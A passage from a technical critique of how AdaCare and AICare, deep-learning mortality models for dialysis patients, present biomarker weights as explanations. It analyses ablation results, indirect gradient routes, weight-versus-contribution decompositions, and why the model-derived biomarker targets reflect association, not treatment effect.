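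| Both, sparsemax weights | 30.98 (2.5) | 33.31 (3.3) | 80.61 (1.9) | 28.95 (0.4) | 34.23 (0.4) | 89.93 (0.2) |
| Both, sigmoid weights | 31.79 (2.0) | 34.46 (3.0) | 81.51 (1.7) | 30.37 (0.4) | 34.29 (0.4) | 90.04 (0.3) |

On the dialysis data, adding biomarker weights alone raised the AUPRC by 0.52 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation between test parts, and the two other measures fell. Adding convolutions alone raised the AUPRC by 3.63 points. Removing the convolutions from the full model lowered it by 4.13 points, while removing the biomarker weights lowered it by 1.02. Most of AdaCare's advantage on these patients therefore comes from the convolutions, which the biomarker weights don't describe.

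The intensive-care results are more favorable to the weights. Adding them to the convolutions raised the AUPRC by 2.00 points, several times the standard deviation. But that standard deviation reflects only the choice of test patients. Retraining the same network from a different random start might also change the score, and resampling the test patients doesn't measure by how much.

The sparsemax version sets some weights to exactly zero, which gives a doctor a shorter list. Ma and colleagues considered it still reliable on the dialysis data because it lost only 0.81 points of AUPRC. But it beat the version without biomarker weights by only 0.21 points, so there is little evidence that its short lists helped the model predict. None of the variants removes the filter weights while keeping the filters, so the value of those weights is unknown.

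These differences look small compared with a discrepancy between the two dialysis papers. For an ordinary GRU on the same cohort, the AICare paper reports an AUPRC of 42.2 per cent, 15 points above the figure in the table, and a slightly lower AUROC of 78.1. The difference between the GRU and full AdaCare is only 4.65 points. Something in the data preparation or training evidently matters more than the architecture, but neither paper identifies it.

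Results elsewhere are mixed. *MiGHT-EHR* (2026) uses AdaCare and a GRU as baselines for a newer model. In predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, AdaCare had a higher AUPRC than the GRU (10.4 against 9.2 per cent) but a lower AUROC (59.1 against 61.1). AdaCare scored higher on both measures for deaths in the later MIMIC-IV database, and the GRU scored higher on both for readmission in MIMIC-III.

### The paths around a biomarker weight

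If the sparsemax version gives our patient's albumin a weight of zero, her current albumin value still enters all 192 filters, along with her values from the previous three visits. The model may then predict a high risk largely because the filter from the earlier example detects a fall in albumin, even though the display shows albumin as having no importance.

The filter weights can't simply be read as biomarker weights, because a filter generally combines all the biomarkers. A weight of 0.9 on filter 37 might refer to a fall in albumin together with a rise in C-reactive protein and a drop in blood pressure. Multiplying each value by its coefficient would trace the filter's output back to individual biomarkers, much as RETAIN's formula does for embeddings, but it would show only what went into the GRU, not what the GRU did with it.

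A widely available version of AdaCare has this problem with its biomarker weights too. *PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that reimplements more than 25 clinical models. Junyi Gao worked on both the toolkit and AdaCare. PyHealth's documentation advises against using embeddings with AdaCare, because the model weights the original features to make itself interpretable. The published code nevertheless converts every input into an embedding, with 128 entries by default, and applies AdaCare to that. The output labeled "feature importance" then contains 128 weights per visit, none of which belongs to a biomarker.

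Earlier visits also affect the prediction through the GRU's hidden state. Suppose the update gate is 0.8 for every entry at every visit. The candidate computed from the current visit then makes up a fifth of the new state, so the current visit's weights cover at most that much of it. About half of what the state contained three visits ago remains (0.8³ = 0.51). To know which results led to today's prediction, a doctor would also need the weights from all the earlier visits and the gate values that determine how much of each visit remains.

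### A biomarker also sets the other weights

Even at a single visit, with the history and the filter outputs held fixed, a biomarker affects the score by more than one route. Write xᵢ for the value of biomarker i and sᵢ for its weight, so that the GRU receives sᵢ × xᵢ. Write gᵢ for the rate at which the score F changes as this weighted value changes. Since every weight depends on every biomarker, the product rule gives:

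∂F/∂xₖ = gₖ × sₖ + sum over all i of (gᵢ × xᵢ × ∂sᵢ/∂xₖ)

The term gₖ × sₖ is the effect that biomarker k would have if all the weights stayed fixed. The sum is the effect the biomarker has by changing the weights, including its own. A display of weights shows only sₖ.

The three-biomarker example from the start of the report shows how large the omitted part can be. The patient has albumin at −1, diastolic pressure at −0.5 and C-reactive protein at +0.5, with weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.82. Suppose g is −1 for albumin, −0.5 for diastolic pressure and +1 for C-reactive protein. The slope of the sigmoid at a weight s is s × (1 − s), which is 0.105 for albumin. Raising C-reactive protein by one unit raises the entry in the compressed list by two, so the albumin weight rises at a rate of 2 × 0.105 = 0.21. Multiplying this by albumin's value of −1 and its g of −1 gives an effect of +0.21 on the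 score. The same calculation for the other weights gives this table.

| Route from C-reactive protein to the score | Effect per unit |
|---|---|
| Its own value, with all weights fixed | +0.82 |
| Its own weight | +0.11 |
| The weight on albumin | +0.21 |
| The weight on diastolic pressure | −0.05 |
| Total | +1.09 |

A quarter of the effect of C-reactive protein passes through the weights, mostly through the weight on albumin. The patient's inflammation leads the model to give more weight to their low albumin, which may be a sensible thing for a model to learn.

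These indirect effects are strongest for weights near 0.5, where the slope of the sigmoid is 0.25, compared with 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. When a weight varies between patients, much of that variation may therefore come from other biomarkers.

Multiplying the gradient by the input to estimate each input's contribution to a prediction can count a weighted value twice when the weight depends on the input. If albumin's weight were proportional to albumin, say s = c × x, the weighted value would be c × x². Its gradient is 2c × x, and multiplying by x gives 2c × x², twice the actual amount. *MambaLRP* (2024) finds this doubling in a family of sequence models whose gates depend on the input, and removes it by treating half of the product as a constant. Integrated gradients from a reference of zero also avoid it, because the gradient averages c × x along the path.

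Another rule gives all the credit to the value that passes through a gate and none to the gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) defends this rule for LSTMs, which are related to the GRU, arguing that their gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. In our example, weighted albumin adds 0.88 to the score, and this rule credits all 0.88 to albumin. If the weight receives half the credit instead, 0.44 goes to the biomarkers that set the weight. C-reactive protein and albumin each supplied half of the compressed entry, so C-reactive protein ends up with 0.22 and albumin with 0.66. Both divisions add up to 0.88, and they differ because the rules treat setting a weight differently, not because of measurement error. Giving C-reactive protein no credit seems hard to defend for AdaCare, since the block exists to let biomarkers affect one another's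 weights.

### A high weight on an ordinary value

Even without these indirect routes, ranking biomarkers by weight can mislead, as it did in the RETAIN example. At visits that were not followed by death within a year, sodium averaged 138.5 millimoles per litre, with a standard deviation of 4.6, and albumin averaged 37.9 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Suppose a patient has a sodium of 138.0 with a weight of 0.9, and an albumin of 25 with a weight of 0.3. In standard deviations from these averages:

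sodium: 0.9 × (138.0 − 138.5) / 4.6 = −0.10

albumin: 0.3 × (25 − 37.9) / 4.3 = −0.90

Sodium ranks first on the display, with three times albumin's weight, but albumin's input to the GRU is nine times as large as sodium's. For the two to matter equally, the GRU's coefficients for sodium would have to be nine times as large as those for albumin, and the doctor could not tell from the display whether they are.

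### When later layers can undo a weight

Those coefficients can also offset a change of scale in the weights, as in the pair of models with albumin weights of 0.5 and 1. In a GRU, they would have to do so in the update gate, the reset gate and the candidate state. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* similarly notes in passing that the classifier after the last block of its image network could absorb a change of scale. Ma and colleagues describe no training penalty that would favor one scale over the other.

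The sigmoid makes an exact exchange harder for weights that vary between patients. No weight can exceed one, so a weight that reaches 0.9 for some patient can't be doubled. Small weights can be halved almost exactly. If albumin's weight is 0.05 in one patient and 0.10 in another, subtracting 0.73 from both scores before the sigmoid turns the weights into 0.025 and 0.051. But if the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, subtracting 1.10 halves the first to 0.25 and lowers the second only to 0.75 instead of 0.45, so the GRU's fixed coefficients can't correct for both patients at once.

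Subtracting a constant also requires an intercept in the block's second layer. The formula Ma and colleagues published has no intercept there, but the PyHealth code does. Without intercepts, a patient exactly average on every biomarker would have a weight of 0.5 on each.

The rescaling argument is exact for constant weights, nearly exact for small ones, and only a rough guide for weights that range widely. Within one trained network, albumin's weights in two patients may still be comparable, because the same later coefficients apply to both. The argument does not support comparing albumin's weight with sodium's, which is the comparison a doctor makes when looking at one patient's weights.

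Ma and colleagues describe the block as giving more weight to predictive features and suppressing unimportant ones. Training optimizes only predictive accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee this behaviour. In *Multifractal Recalibration of Neural Networks for Medical Imaging Segmentation*, Martins, Coimbra and Renna (2025) examined several kinds of recalibration layer in networks that outline skin lesions, bowel polyps and breast tumours. The layers did not seem to learn to filter out uninformative channels. Their effectiveness seemed to be linked instead to how much their weights varied from image to image. Recalibration layers may behave differently on laboratory values, but the assumption needs testing there too.

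### The claims about causes of death

Because one well-chosen patient is weak evidence for an explanation, Ma and colleagues averaged the biomarker weights over dialysis patients in the validation sets, grouped by cause of death. They drew three medical conclusions. Albumin was strongly related to bad outcomes, especially deaths from peritonitis. Urea was related to gastrointestinal disease and to cachexia (severe wasting). Chlorine (the level of chloride in the blood) was strongly related to bad outcomes, especially cachexia and infection. They presented the chlorine result as a noteworthy finding that medical research had not fully explored. They also reported that a panel of 12 practitioners found the model's explanations highly consistent with their experience.

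The cohort is small for this purpose, with 656 patients and 261 deaths. The table lists the number of deaths from each cause, as given in the AICare paper, alongside the causes that each model's weights linked to albumin, urea or chlorine.

| Cause of death | Deaths | AdaCare | AICare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebrovascular disease | 74 | | Albumin |
| Infection | 33 | Chlorine | Chlorine |
| Cancer | 23 | | |
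| Cardiovascular disease | 21 | | |
| Peritonitis | 21 | Albumin | Albumin, urea |
| Gastrointestinal disease | 17 | Urea | Albumin |
| Peripheral vascular disease | 13 | | Albumin, urea |
| Cachexia | 9 | Urea, chlorine | Chlorine |
| Other | 50 | | |

Two of the three conclusions mention cachexia, which killed nine patients. If a biomarker's weight varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2, two standard errors of the average weight are 0.13 for these nine patients and 0.05 for the 74 who died of cerebrovascular disease. Counting each patient's visits separately would add less information than the same number of independent measurements, because successive visits resemble each other and some of their values are the same result carried forward.

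With 16 biomarkers and nine causes, there are also 144 averages. Even if the true weights did not differ between causes, about seven of them would fall more than two standard errors from the expected value by chance. Ma and colleagues give no margins of error for the averages, so readers can't tell whether the three conclusions are due to chance.

Cross-validation can also create a false association. A separately trained network produces the weights for each of the ten test parts, and the scale of a biomarker's weights may differ between networks. There are only nine cachexia patients, so at least one part has none. If most of them happened to fall in parts where the network gave urea a high weight for everyone, urea would appear to be related to cachexia even if these patients' weights were no different from those of other patients in the same part.

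Even if the averages were precise and came from a single network, they would need careful reading, because AdaCare learned to predict death rather than its causes, and its biomarker weights depend only on the current laboratory values. A high average chlorine weight in cachexia means that the combination of values common in these patients produces a high chlorine weight. As the product rule showed, their albumin or urea might cause this even if their chlorine is unremarkable. Ma and colleagues also support the albumin conclusion with medical studies of low or falling albumin, but the weight can respond only to the low value itself and not to a fall, which only the filters and the GRU can detect.

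Comparison with AICare partially tests each conclusion, since the two models have different architectures but learned from the same patients. Both models' weights indicate that albumin matters in peritonitis, although AICare's emphasize other causes more. The models highlight no common cause for urea, but the same two for chlorine, cachexia and infection. This makes the chlorine result less likely to be specific to one network, but both models could have learned the same chance pattern from the same nine cachexia patients. Checking this would require patients from elsewhere. The AICare paper includes a second cohort of 1,363 haemodialysis patients from another Beijing hospital, but its records don't include chlorine.

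## AICare: how weight and contribution come apart in a dialysis model

AdaCare feeds all its weighted inputs into a single GRU, so nobody can separate albumin's part of the risk score from sodium's. AICare, a later model from much of the same group, keeps the biomarkers separate until almost the end. Ma and colleagues posted it as a preprint in January 2023 and published it in *Patterns* that December, using the same Beijing dialysis cohort. They define a biomarker's importance score as how much it contributes to the prediction, but the score they display is its weight. The model's equations contain both a weight and a contribution for every biomarker, so we can check whether the two agree.

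### A separate network for each biomarker

Each of the 16 biomarkers has its own GRU, which takes only that biomarker's results as input. The GRU processes the series forwards, from the first visit to the current one, and backwards. The model adds the final states of the two passes to get a list of numbers, fₙ, that summarises the history of biomarker n. A single layer turns age, sex, height and diabetes, which the hospital recorded once when dialysis began, into a similar list, f₀.

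AICare averages all 17 lists into one summary of the patient and computes the weights from it:

query = W × summary

keyₙ = Wₙ × fₙ

matchₙ = query · keyₙ

weights α₁ … α₁₆ = softmax or sparsemax of the 16 matches

A biomarker's key depends only on its own history, while the query depends on the whole record, so the same albumin history can receive a high weight in one patient and a low weight in another. Ma and colleagues took the idea of summarising before weighting from the squeeze-and-excitation block, but AICare's weights add up to one, unlike that block's sigmoid weights.

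The last step is linear. With w and w₀ for the learned coefficients and b for a constant:

score = w · (α₁f₁ + … + α₁₆f₁₆) + w₀ · f₀ + b

A sigmoid turns the score into the probability of death within a year.

### How accurate the model is

Ma and colleagues tested AICare on the peritoneal dialysis patients by ten-fold cross-validation, and also trained and tested it on the haemodialysis cohort. The table gives the average results for AICare and three of the nine models they compared it with, with standard deviations across test parts in brackets.

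| Model | Peritoneal AUPRC | Peritoneal AUROC | Haemodialysis AUPRC | Haemodialysis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICare | 0.472 (0.075) | 0.816 (0.033) | 0.325 (0.122) | 0.743 (0.088) |
| GRU | 0.422 (0.109) | 0.781 (0.047) | 0.252 (0.086) | 0.702 (0.083) |
| Transformer | 0.406 (0.097) | 0.789 (0.047) | 0.256 (0.096) | 0.695 (0.100) |
| Logistic regression | 0.370 (0.084) | 0.610 (0.044) | 0.166 (0.076) | 0.522 (0.031) |

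On the peritoneal dialysis patients, AICare's AUPRC was 0.050 higher than the GRU's. This difference is smaller than either model's standard deviation, but those deviations largely reflect how much the patients differ between test parts, and a small advantage that recurs in most parts can still be real. Ma and colleagues mark the result as significant at p < 0.01 without naming the test. The advantage may not come from the weights, because their comparison includes no version of AICare with equal weights. They also mention only the time series when describing the GRU, so AICare may have gained from knowing the patients' ages.

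The AUROC of 0.61 for logistic regression looks wrong. If albumin values are roughly normally distributed with the published means and standard deviations, ranking patients by albumin alone gives an AUROC of about 0.74, and a logistic regression that includes albumin should not score so much lower. Perhaps the AUROC was computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. A doctor can read contributions directly off a logistic regression, and this table is weak evidence that AICare's extra complexity is needed.

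Accuracy also varied with the cause of death. The AUROC was 0.88 for patients who died of cachexia but only 0.55, barely better than guessing, for those who died of cerebrovascular disease. Ma and colleagues call albumin an especially strong indicator of cerebrovascular deaths because the model gave it a high average weight in those patients, even though the model could hardly predict their deaths.

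### Splitting the score into contributions

Because the output is linear, the multiplication by w can be done before the sum instead of after it:

own scoreₙ = w · fₙ

score = α₁ × own score₁ + … + α₁₆ × own score₁₆ + w₀ · f₀ + b

A biomarker's own score is what it would add to the total if it had all the weight. Its contribution is its weight times its own score. The contributions, the baseline term and the constant add up exactly to the model's score. This assumes that the lists in the final sum are the outputs of the separate GRUs.

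Suppose the model uses only three biomarkers for our dialysis patient, with these invented numbers. The last column shows how much the score would change if we dropped a biomarker from the sum and scaled up the other weights so they again sum to one.

| Biomarker | Weight | Own score | Contribution | Change if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diastolic pressure | 0.40 | +0.4 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Albumin | 0.35 | +2.0 | +0.70 | −0.53 |
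| C-reactive protein | 0.25 | +0.6 | +0.15 | +0.14 |

The contributions total 1.01. If her age and other baseline data add 0.90 and the constant is −2.60, the score is −0.69 and the predicted risk is 33 per cent. Diastolic pressure has the largest weight, but albumin contributes more than four times as much to the score.

The baseline data contribute more than albumin in this example, but they have no weight, so a display of the 16 weights can't show their influence. Age is probably important in the real model too, because 75 per cent of the patients aged 80 or over died during the study, compared with 10 per cent of those under 40.

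The last column shows that dropping diastolic pressure raises the score, even though it contributes +0.16, because its weight passes to biomarkers with higher own scores. In a weighted average, a biomarker pulls the total down whenever its own score is below the average, even if that score is positive. If all three own scores were 2.0, the biomarkers would together add 2.0 however the model divided the weights.

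The split is exact but not unique. Because the weights total one, subtracting 1 from every own score and adding 1 to the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. But the contributions become −0.24, +0.35 and −0.10, and diastolic pressure now seems to lower the risk. The effect of dropping a biomarker doesn't depend on this choice of zero, so it is a useful check on the contributions. In this example, albumin is the main reason for the high score by either measure.

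*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), an analysis of transformers, similarly argues that attention weights alone leave out the vectors they multiply, and it proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. That would improve on AICare's display, but length has no sign, and a long vector adds nothing to the score if the products of its entries with w cancel when summed. Because AICare's output is linear, one multiplication per biomarker gives its signed contribution to the score.

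### High weights on good and bad results

Ma and colleagues plotted each biomarker's weight against its value at each visit to see how its importance varied. For albumin, diastolic pressure and chloride, the average weight formed a V. Albumin's weight was lowest at about 32 grams per litre. Albumin received more than half of the total weight when its value was below 23, and often from half to all of it when its value was above 40.

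A weight of 54 per cent on albumin may therefore be alarming or reassuring. For one woman in the study, the weight on albumin was 53.9 per cent when her level had fallen from 38 to 20.8. At her next visit, the last before she died of digestive disease, her predicted risk was 90.3 per cent. A patient with an albumin of 42 could have the same weight on albumin and a low predicted risk.

This is reasonable for a weighted average, because a very good albumin result can lower the score only if it receives some weight. Training should therefore favour high weights at both extremes. Very good results are also far more common than very bad ones. If albumin follows a bell curve with the published averages and standard deviations, about 3,500 of the 12,000 labeled visits had values above 40 and only about a dozen had values below 23. The true distribution probably has longer tails, but a doctor who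 read a high albumin weight as a warning would still usually be wrong.

The weight is also misleading at the bottom of the V, where albumin tends to receive its lowest weight. Our patient's albumin of 33.8 is close to that turning point, yet it is the average at visits followed by death within a year.

Ma and colleagues color each dot by the patient's predicted risk, which shows that risk is generally higher when albumin is lower. But the color reflects the whole prediction, so a patient with excellent albumin and very low blood pressure could have a red dot even though albumin was lowering the score.

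Most other biomarkers had L-shaped curves, with weight on one side of a turning point and almost none on the other. Systolic pressure and haemoglobin received weight at low values, which are the dangerous ones. C-reactive protein, however, received more weight at low, reassuring values and almost none above 16 milligrams per litre, including at the levels seen in severe inflammation.

The model may still respond strongly to that inflammation. Suppose a low C-reactive protein has a weight of 0.2 and an own score of −2, so it contributes −0.4. If inflammation raises the value and its weight falls to zero, this risk-lowering contribution disappears and the other biomarkers take over its share of the weight. The predicted risk can rise sharply because C-reactive protein has changed, even though its weight is now zero.

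### What a weight near zero leaves out

When systolic pressure was above 130 mm Hg, its weight fell below 1 per cent. Ma and colleagues concluded that systolic pressure in this range no longer affects the model's representation of the patient's health. But a rise from 110 to 140 clearly can affect that representation, because it removes a term that had weight at 110. Their claim must therefore be that differences within the upper range, such as between 140 and 170, have no effect.

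The equations don't guarantee that either. Systolic pressure supplies one of the 17 lists in the patient summary, whatever weight it later receives. The summary determines the query, and the query helps to set all 16 weights. For the softmax version, the effect of a small change in the value xₖ of biomarker k is:

∂score/∂xₖ = αₖ × ∂(own scoreₖ)/∂xₖ + sum over all n of αₙ × (own scoreₙ − A) × ∂matchₙ/∂xₖ

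Here A is the weighted average of the biomarkers' own scores. When αₖ is near zero, the part before the sum almost disappears, but the sum remains because it includes the biomarkers that do have weight.

Suppose our example includes a fourth biomarker, systolic pressure, with a weight of zero. Raising it from 140 to 170 changes the query, and the weights shift to 0.30 for diastolic pressure, 0.50 for albumin and 0.20 for C-reactive protein. The sum of the three contributions rises from 1.01 to 1.24, and the predicted risk rises from 33 to 39 per cent. Systolic pressure still has a weight of zero, and the display would attribute the change to albumin.

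AdaCare had the same indirect route, but here it affects a specific published claim. That claim covers more than half of the visits, since the median systolic pressure was 135 at visits not followed by death within a year. The trained model's predictions may in fact be unaffected by differences in pressure above 130. One could test this by replacing values of 170 with 140, leaving the rest of the record unchanged and comparing the predictions. Ma and colleagues do not report such a test, but they released the training data, and the code is in a public archive, *XianfengJiao/AICare* (2023).

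### Softmax for predictions, sparsemax for findings

The curves and the accuracy figures may come from different networks. In the preprint's appendix, Ma and colleagues write that they used softmax for the predictions and sparsemax to extract the medical findings. They chose sparsemax because it lets the most critical features dominate, and they note that it slightly reduces accuracy but don't say by how much.

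The choice between sparsemax and softmax can change a weight a lot. If albumin's match is 1 and the other 15 are all 0, sparsemax gives albumin 100 per cent of the weight, while softmax gives it 15 per cent, because e/(e + 15) = 0.15. To reach 99 per cent under softmax, albumin's match would have to exceed the others by 7.3.

Ma and colleagues infer from albumin weights of up to 100 per cent that the model can predict survival from albumin alone. This holds at most for the sparsemax version. Even in that version, the other biomarkers help to set the weight of 100 per cent, and age and diabetes enter the score separately.

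The appendix doesn't explain how they switched between the two functions. If they trained a second network with sparsemax, the curves describe that network, whose accuracy is unknown. If they trained one network with softmax and replaced the function afterwards, the reported accuracy comes from predictions that didn't use the sparsemax weights. Either way, the AUPRC of 0.472 is not evidence for the curves. The L shapes are particularly uncertain because sparsemax, unlike softmax, sets small weights to zero. Plotting the softmax weights against the same laboratory values would show how much of each curve's shape depends on sparsemax.

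### A patient who died of gastrointestinal bleeding

Ma and colleagues also describe four individual patients. They give the most detailed weights for a man with glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidney's filters, who started peritoneal dialysis in April 2006. His predicted risk was 12.1 per cent in July 2010 and later peaked three times.

| Visit | Predicted risk | Notable results | Published weights |
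|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2011 | 37.5% | Blood pressure down from 100/60 to 96/44 | Albumin 33.8%, diastolic 26.3%, systolic 12% |
| 24 July 2014 | 57.6% | Blood pressure 73/40 | Systolic 28.1%, diastolic 24.3% |
| 28 September 2015 | 63.4% | Haemoglobin down from 92 to 78 g/L, albumin 29.1 g/L | Haemoglobin 26.1%, albumin 25.5% |

He died of gastrointestinal bleeding on 24 November 2015. Ma and colleagues conclude that AICare accurately captured his abnormal blood pressure and haemoglobin, and note that low haemoglobin is a main sign of such bleeding.

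The weights at the last peak can't show that haemoglobin drove the prediction. If haemoglobin's own score was +0.44 and albumin's was +3, haemoglobin contributed 0.11 and albumin 0.77. If their scores were instead +2.93 and +0.44, the contributions were nearly reversed. The predicted risk and the published weights would be the same in both cases. Ma and colleagues could have settled the question by publishing each biomarker's own score.

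The agreement with the cause of death is also weak evidence. Haemoglobin's weight exceeded albumin's by only 0.6 percentage points, and ranking albumin first would have looked equally convincing, since Ma and colleagues link both biomarkers to deaths from gastrointestinal disease. The researchers also knew how the patient had died when they interpreted the weights.

His second peak came 16 months before his death, so a prediction that he would probably die within a year did not come true. The high weights on his blood pressure may still faithfully explain that prediction.

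In another case, a 66-year-old man's haemoglobin fell from 130 to 61 grams per litre and his diastolic pressure from 79 to 52. AICare gave these biomarkers weights of 31.0 and 19.8 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute the weights to both the abnormal values and their decline. AICare can respond to a decline because each GRU reads the whole series, but the weight doesn't show whether haemoglobin has just fallen to 61 or has been there for years. Running the model on a record with a constant haemoglobin of 61 would separate the effect of the low value from that of the decline.

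### What separate channels gain over AdaCare

AICare's biomarker weights can respond to a patient's history, which improves on AdaCare, whose weights depend only on the current visit. In AICare, albumin's weight multiplies a summary of all the albumin results so far. Other biomarkers affect albumin's term only through that weight.

AICare's weights are also easier to convert into contributions than AdaCare's. AICare applies the same coefficients w to every biomarker's list, so the contributions of albumin and sodium are in the same units, whereas AdaCare's GRU leaves no fixed coefficient to multiply each weighted value by. Unlike RETAIN, however, AICare doesn't divide a biomarker's contribution among visits, so a doctor can't tell whether today's albumin or last year's mattered more.

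These advantages depend on the channels staying separate, and the preprint is ambiguous about whether they do. Its output equation puts a star on each biomarker's list, fₙ*, without defining the star. The notation probably comes from *ConCare* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier model by the same group that also uses one GRU per biomarker. In ConCare, the starred lists are the output of a further self-attention step, which recomputes each biomarker's list using all the others, because a glucose result, for example, means something different in a patient with diabetes. The preprint describes no such step for AICare, so the star may be left over from ConCare. If AICare does include the step, the contributions still add up to the score, but the term labeled "albumin" also contains information from other biomarkers.

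The current version of AICare definitely includes this mixing. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) adapted it from ConCare and describe it in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*; it is now in use at the participating hospitals. After the separate GRUs, a transformer block combines information across biomarkers before a final attention layer weights and adds the results. Even the signed contribution of the "albumin" term would therefore no longer reflect albumin alone. A low albumin could raise the predicted risk through the haemoglobin term, and a new C-reactive protein result could change the albumin term.

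The interface nevertheless defines a biomarker's importance as its contribution to the final prediction, scaled between 0 and 1, which leaves out the sign. The system also sends the weights to a large language model, labels them as key factors influencing the prediction, and instructs it to focus on the highest ones and give specific clinical advice.

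## AICare's target values: importance read as advice on treatment

In the 2023 paper, Ma and colleagues used AICare's weights, without a language model, to set target values for 15 of the 16 biomarkers in patients on peritoneal dialysis. Each target is their own interpretation of a curve that plots the biomarker's weight against its laboratory value. They write that "AICare recommends" these values, but the network outputs only a probability of death and a set of weights.

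### From a turning point to a target

For example, Ma and colleagues advise keeping systolic pressure at 130 mm Hg or slightly higher, because its weight fell almost to zero above 130 and most visits with very low pressure had a high predicted risk. They say a further rise does little to reduce the risk of death. Where the curve was V-shaped, they advise values above the bottom of the V. For glucose and C-reactive protein, low values went with low predicted risk, so they used the turning point as an upper limit.

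The table lists all the targets, with the usual range for outpatients and the paper's verdict on whether the two agree.

| Biomarker | Advised value | Usual range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin (g/L) | Above 32, the higher the better | 40–55 | Consistent |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | Above 96, the higher the better | 96–106 | Consistent |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | At least 135.5 | 135–145 | Consistent |
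| Potassium (mmol/L) | At least 4 | 3.5–5.5 | Consistent |
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | At least 114 | 115–150 | Consistent |
| Glucose (mmol/L) | At most 6 | 3.9–6.1 | Consistent |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | At most 16 | 0.5–10 | Consistent |
| Diastolic pressure (mm Hg) | Above 70, the higher the better | 60–80 | Partly |
| Calcium (mmol/L) | At least 2.5 | 2.25–2.75 | Partly |
| CO₂ combining power (mmol/L) | At least 25 | 20–29 | Partly |
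| Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | At least 130 | 100–120 | Not consistent |
| Creatinine (μmol/L) | At least 900 | 62–115 | Not consistent |
| Urea (mmol/L) | At least 20 | 3.1–9 | Not consistent |
| Phosphorus (mmol/L) | At least 1.5 | 1.1–1.3 | Not consistent |
| Body weight (kg) | At least 59 | None given | None |
| White blood cells (10⁹/L) | None | 3.5–9.5 | None |

Seven targets count as consistent, three as partly consistent and four as inconsistent. These verdicts don't seem to follow a rule. The limits for phosphorus and C-reactive protein both lie above the top of the usual range, but only phosphorus counts as inconsistent. An albumin of 34 satisfies the advice to stay above 32 but is well below the usual minimum of 40.

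The comparison would prove little even with a clear rule, because the usual ranges describe people without kidney failure. Ma and colleagues call the creatinine range unsuitable for dialysis patients. Most of the targets also have no upper limit, so "at least 4" for potassium would include a level of 7, which can stop the heart.

The targets may mainly describe this group of patients. All 15 except albumin's lie within about 0.7 standard deviations of the cohort's average, and those for urea and haemoglobin are almost identical to it. A network trained on patients with different averages could well produce different targets. Potassium, for example, averaged about 5.0 in the haemodialysis cohort and 4.3 in the peritoneal dialysis patients.

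Many patients who were doing well would also miss the targets. At visits not followed by death within a year, the median was 853 for creatinine, 19.8 for urea and 2.39 for calcium, so patients missed each target at more than half of these visits.

### Creatinine and muscle

Muscle releases creatinine at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys clear it from the blood, so in most people a high level is a sign of failing kidneys. Dialysis patients have already lost most of their kidney function, so differences in their creatinine levels depend more on muscle mass. Ma and colleagues explain their curve by describing low creatinine as a proxy for low muscle mass and poor nutrition.

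The link with survival is probably real. Creatinine averaged 780 at visits followed by death within a year and 869 at the others. In the haemodialysis cohort, Ma and colleagues found an even wider gap, 785 against 933. A model that predicts death is right to use this information. But if their explanation is correct, one cause has two separate effects:

loss of muscle → lower creatinine

loss of muscle → higher risk of death

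Nothing in this structure leads from creatinine to death, so raising creatinine by itself would not help the patient.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 500 have lost muscle. Of these, 20 per cent die within a year, compared with 5 per cent of the other 500. Creatinine is below 900 in 400 of the patients who have lost muscle and in 100 of the rest.

| Creatinine | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
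|---|---|---|---|
| Below 900 | 500 | 80 + 5 = 85 | 17% |
| 900 or above | 500 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 8% |

A model whose only input is creatinine should predict 17 per cent for the first group and 8 per cent for the second. Suppose doctors give the first group a creatine supplement, which the body converts to creatinine, and it raises everyone's level above 900 without adding muscle. The model's prediction for this group drops to 8 per cent, or 40 deaths, but 85 of the patients still die.

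The model in this example is as accurate as creatinine allows, and a perfectly faithful explanation of it would correctly state that low creatinine raised the predicted risk. The advice to raise creatinine would still be useless. The model and the advice concern two different probabilities:

prediction: P(death within a year, given that creatinine is found to be 900)

treatment: P(death within a year, given that a doctor raises creatinine to 900)

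A better explanation method can't close this gap. It can only describe the model more accurately, and the model has learned the first probability.

In practice, some ways of raising creatinine would do harm. The level depends on two quantities:

creatinine level = amount released per day / volume of blood cleared per day

Suppose our 66-year-old dialysis patient has a creatinine of 740, close to the median at visits followed by death. Her muscles release 5,920 micromoles a day, and dialysis and her remaining kidney function together clear the equivalent of 8 litres of blood a day. She would reach the target of 900 if she gained enough muscle to release 22 per cent more creatinine, or if her doctor cut her dialysis so that she cleared only 6.6 litres a day. Gaining muscle may well improve her chances, but cutting dialysis may worsen them because it would remove less waste.

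AICare could not easily distinguish these two routes because its inputs include no records of medication or of how well dialysis is working, both of which Ma and colleagues hope to add. Other results, such as urea and potassium, might be a sign of worse dialysis, but higher urea would also count as progress towards a target.

Using one target for everyone is also a problem, because a small elderly woman normally has less muscle than a large young man. Ma and colleagues call the value of 900 a rough recommendation and plan separate values for groups such as men and women. Those would fit patients better, but each would still be based on an association.

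### Urea and albumin

The body makes urea when it breaks down protein, and removing urea is one of the purposes of dialysis. The advised minimum of 20 is more than twice the usual upper limit. Ma and colleagues suggest that urea indicates nutritional status, which makes sense because a patient who eats little protein produces little urea. If an undernourished patient starts to eat better, the food may raise her urea and improve her health, but the higher urea does not cause the improvement.

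Urea can also rise because dialysis is failing, or because the patient is bleeding into the stomach and digesting the protein in the blood. In someone like the man who died of gastrointestinal bleeding, a rise from 17 to 22 could be a warning, although it would count as an improvement in the table.

A fixed minimum for urea can mean little for haemodialysis patients. At visits not followed by death within a year, urea averaged 45.5 before a dialysis session and 15.1 after it. A typical patient would meet the target before the session and miss it afterwards because dialysis had lowered their urea as intended.

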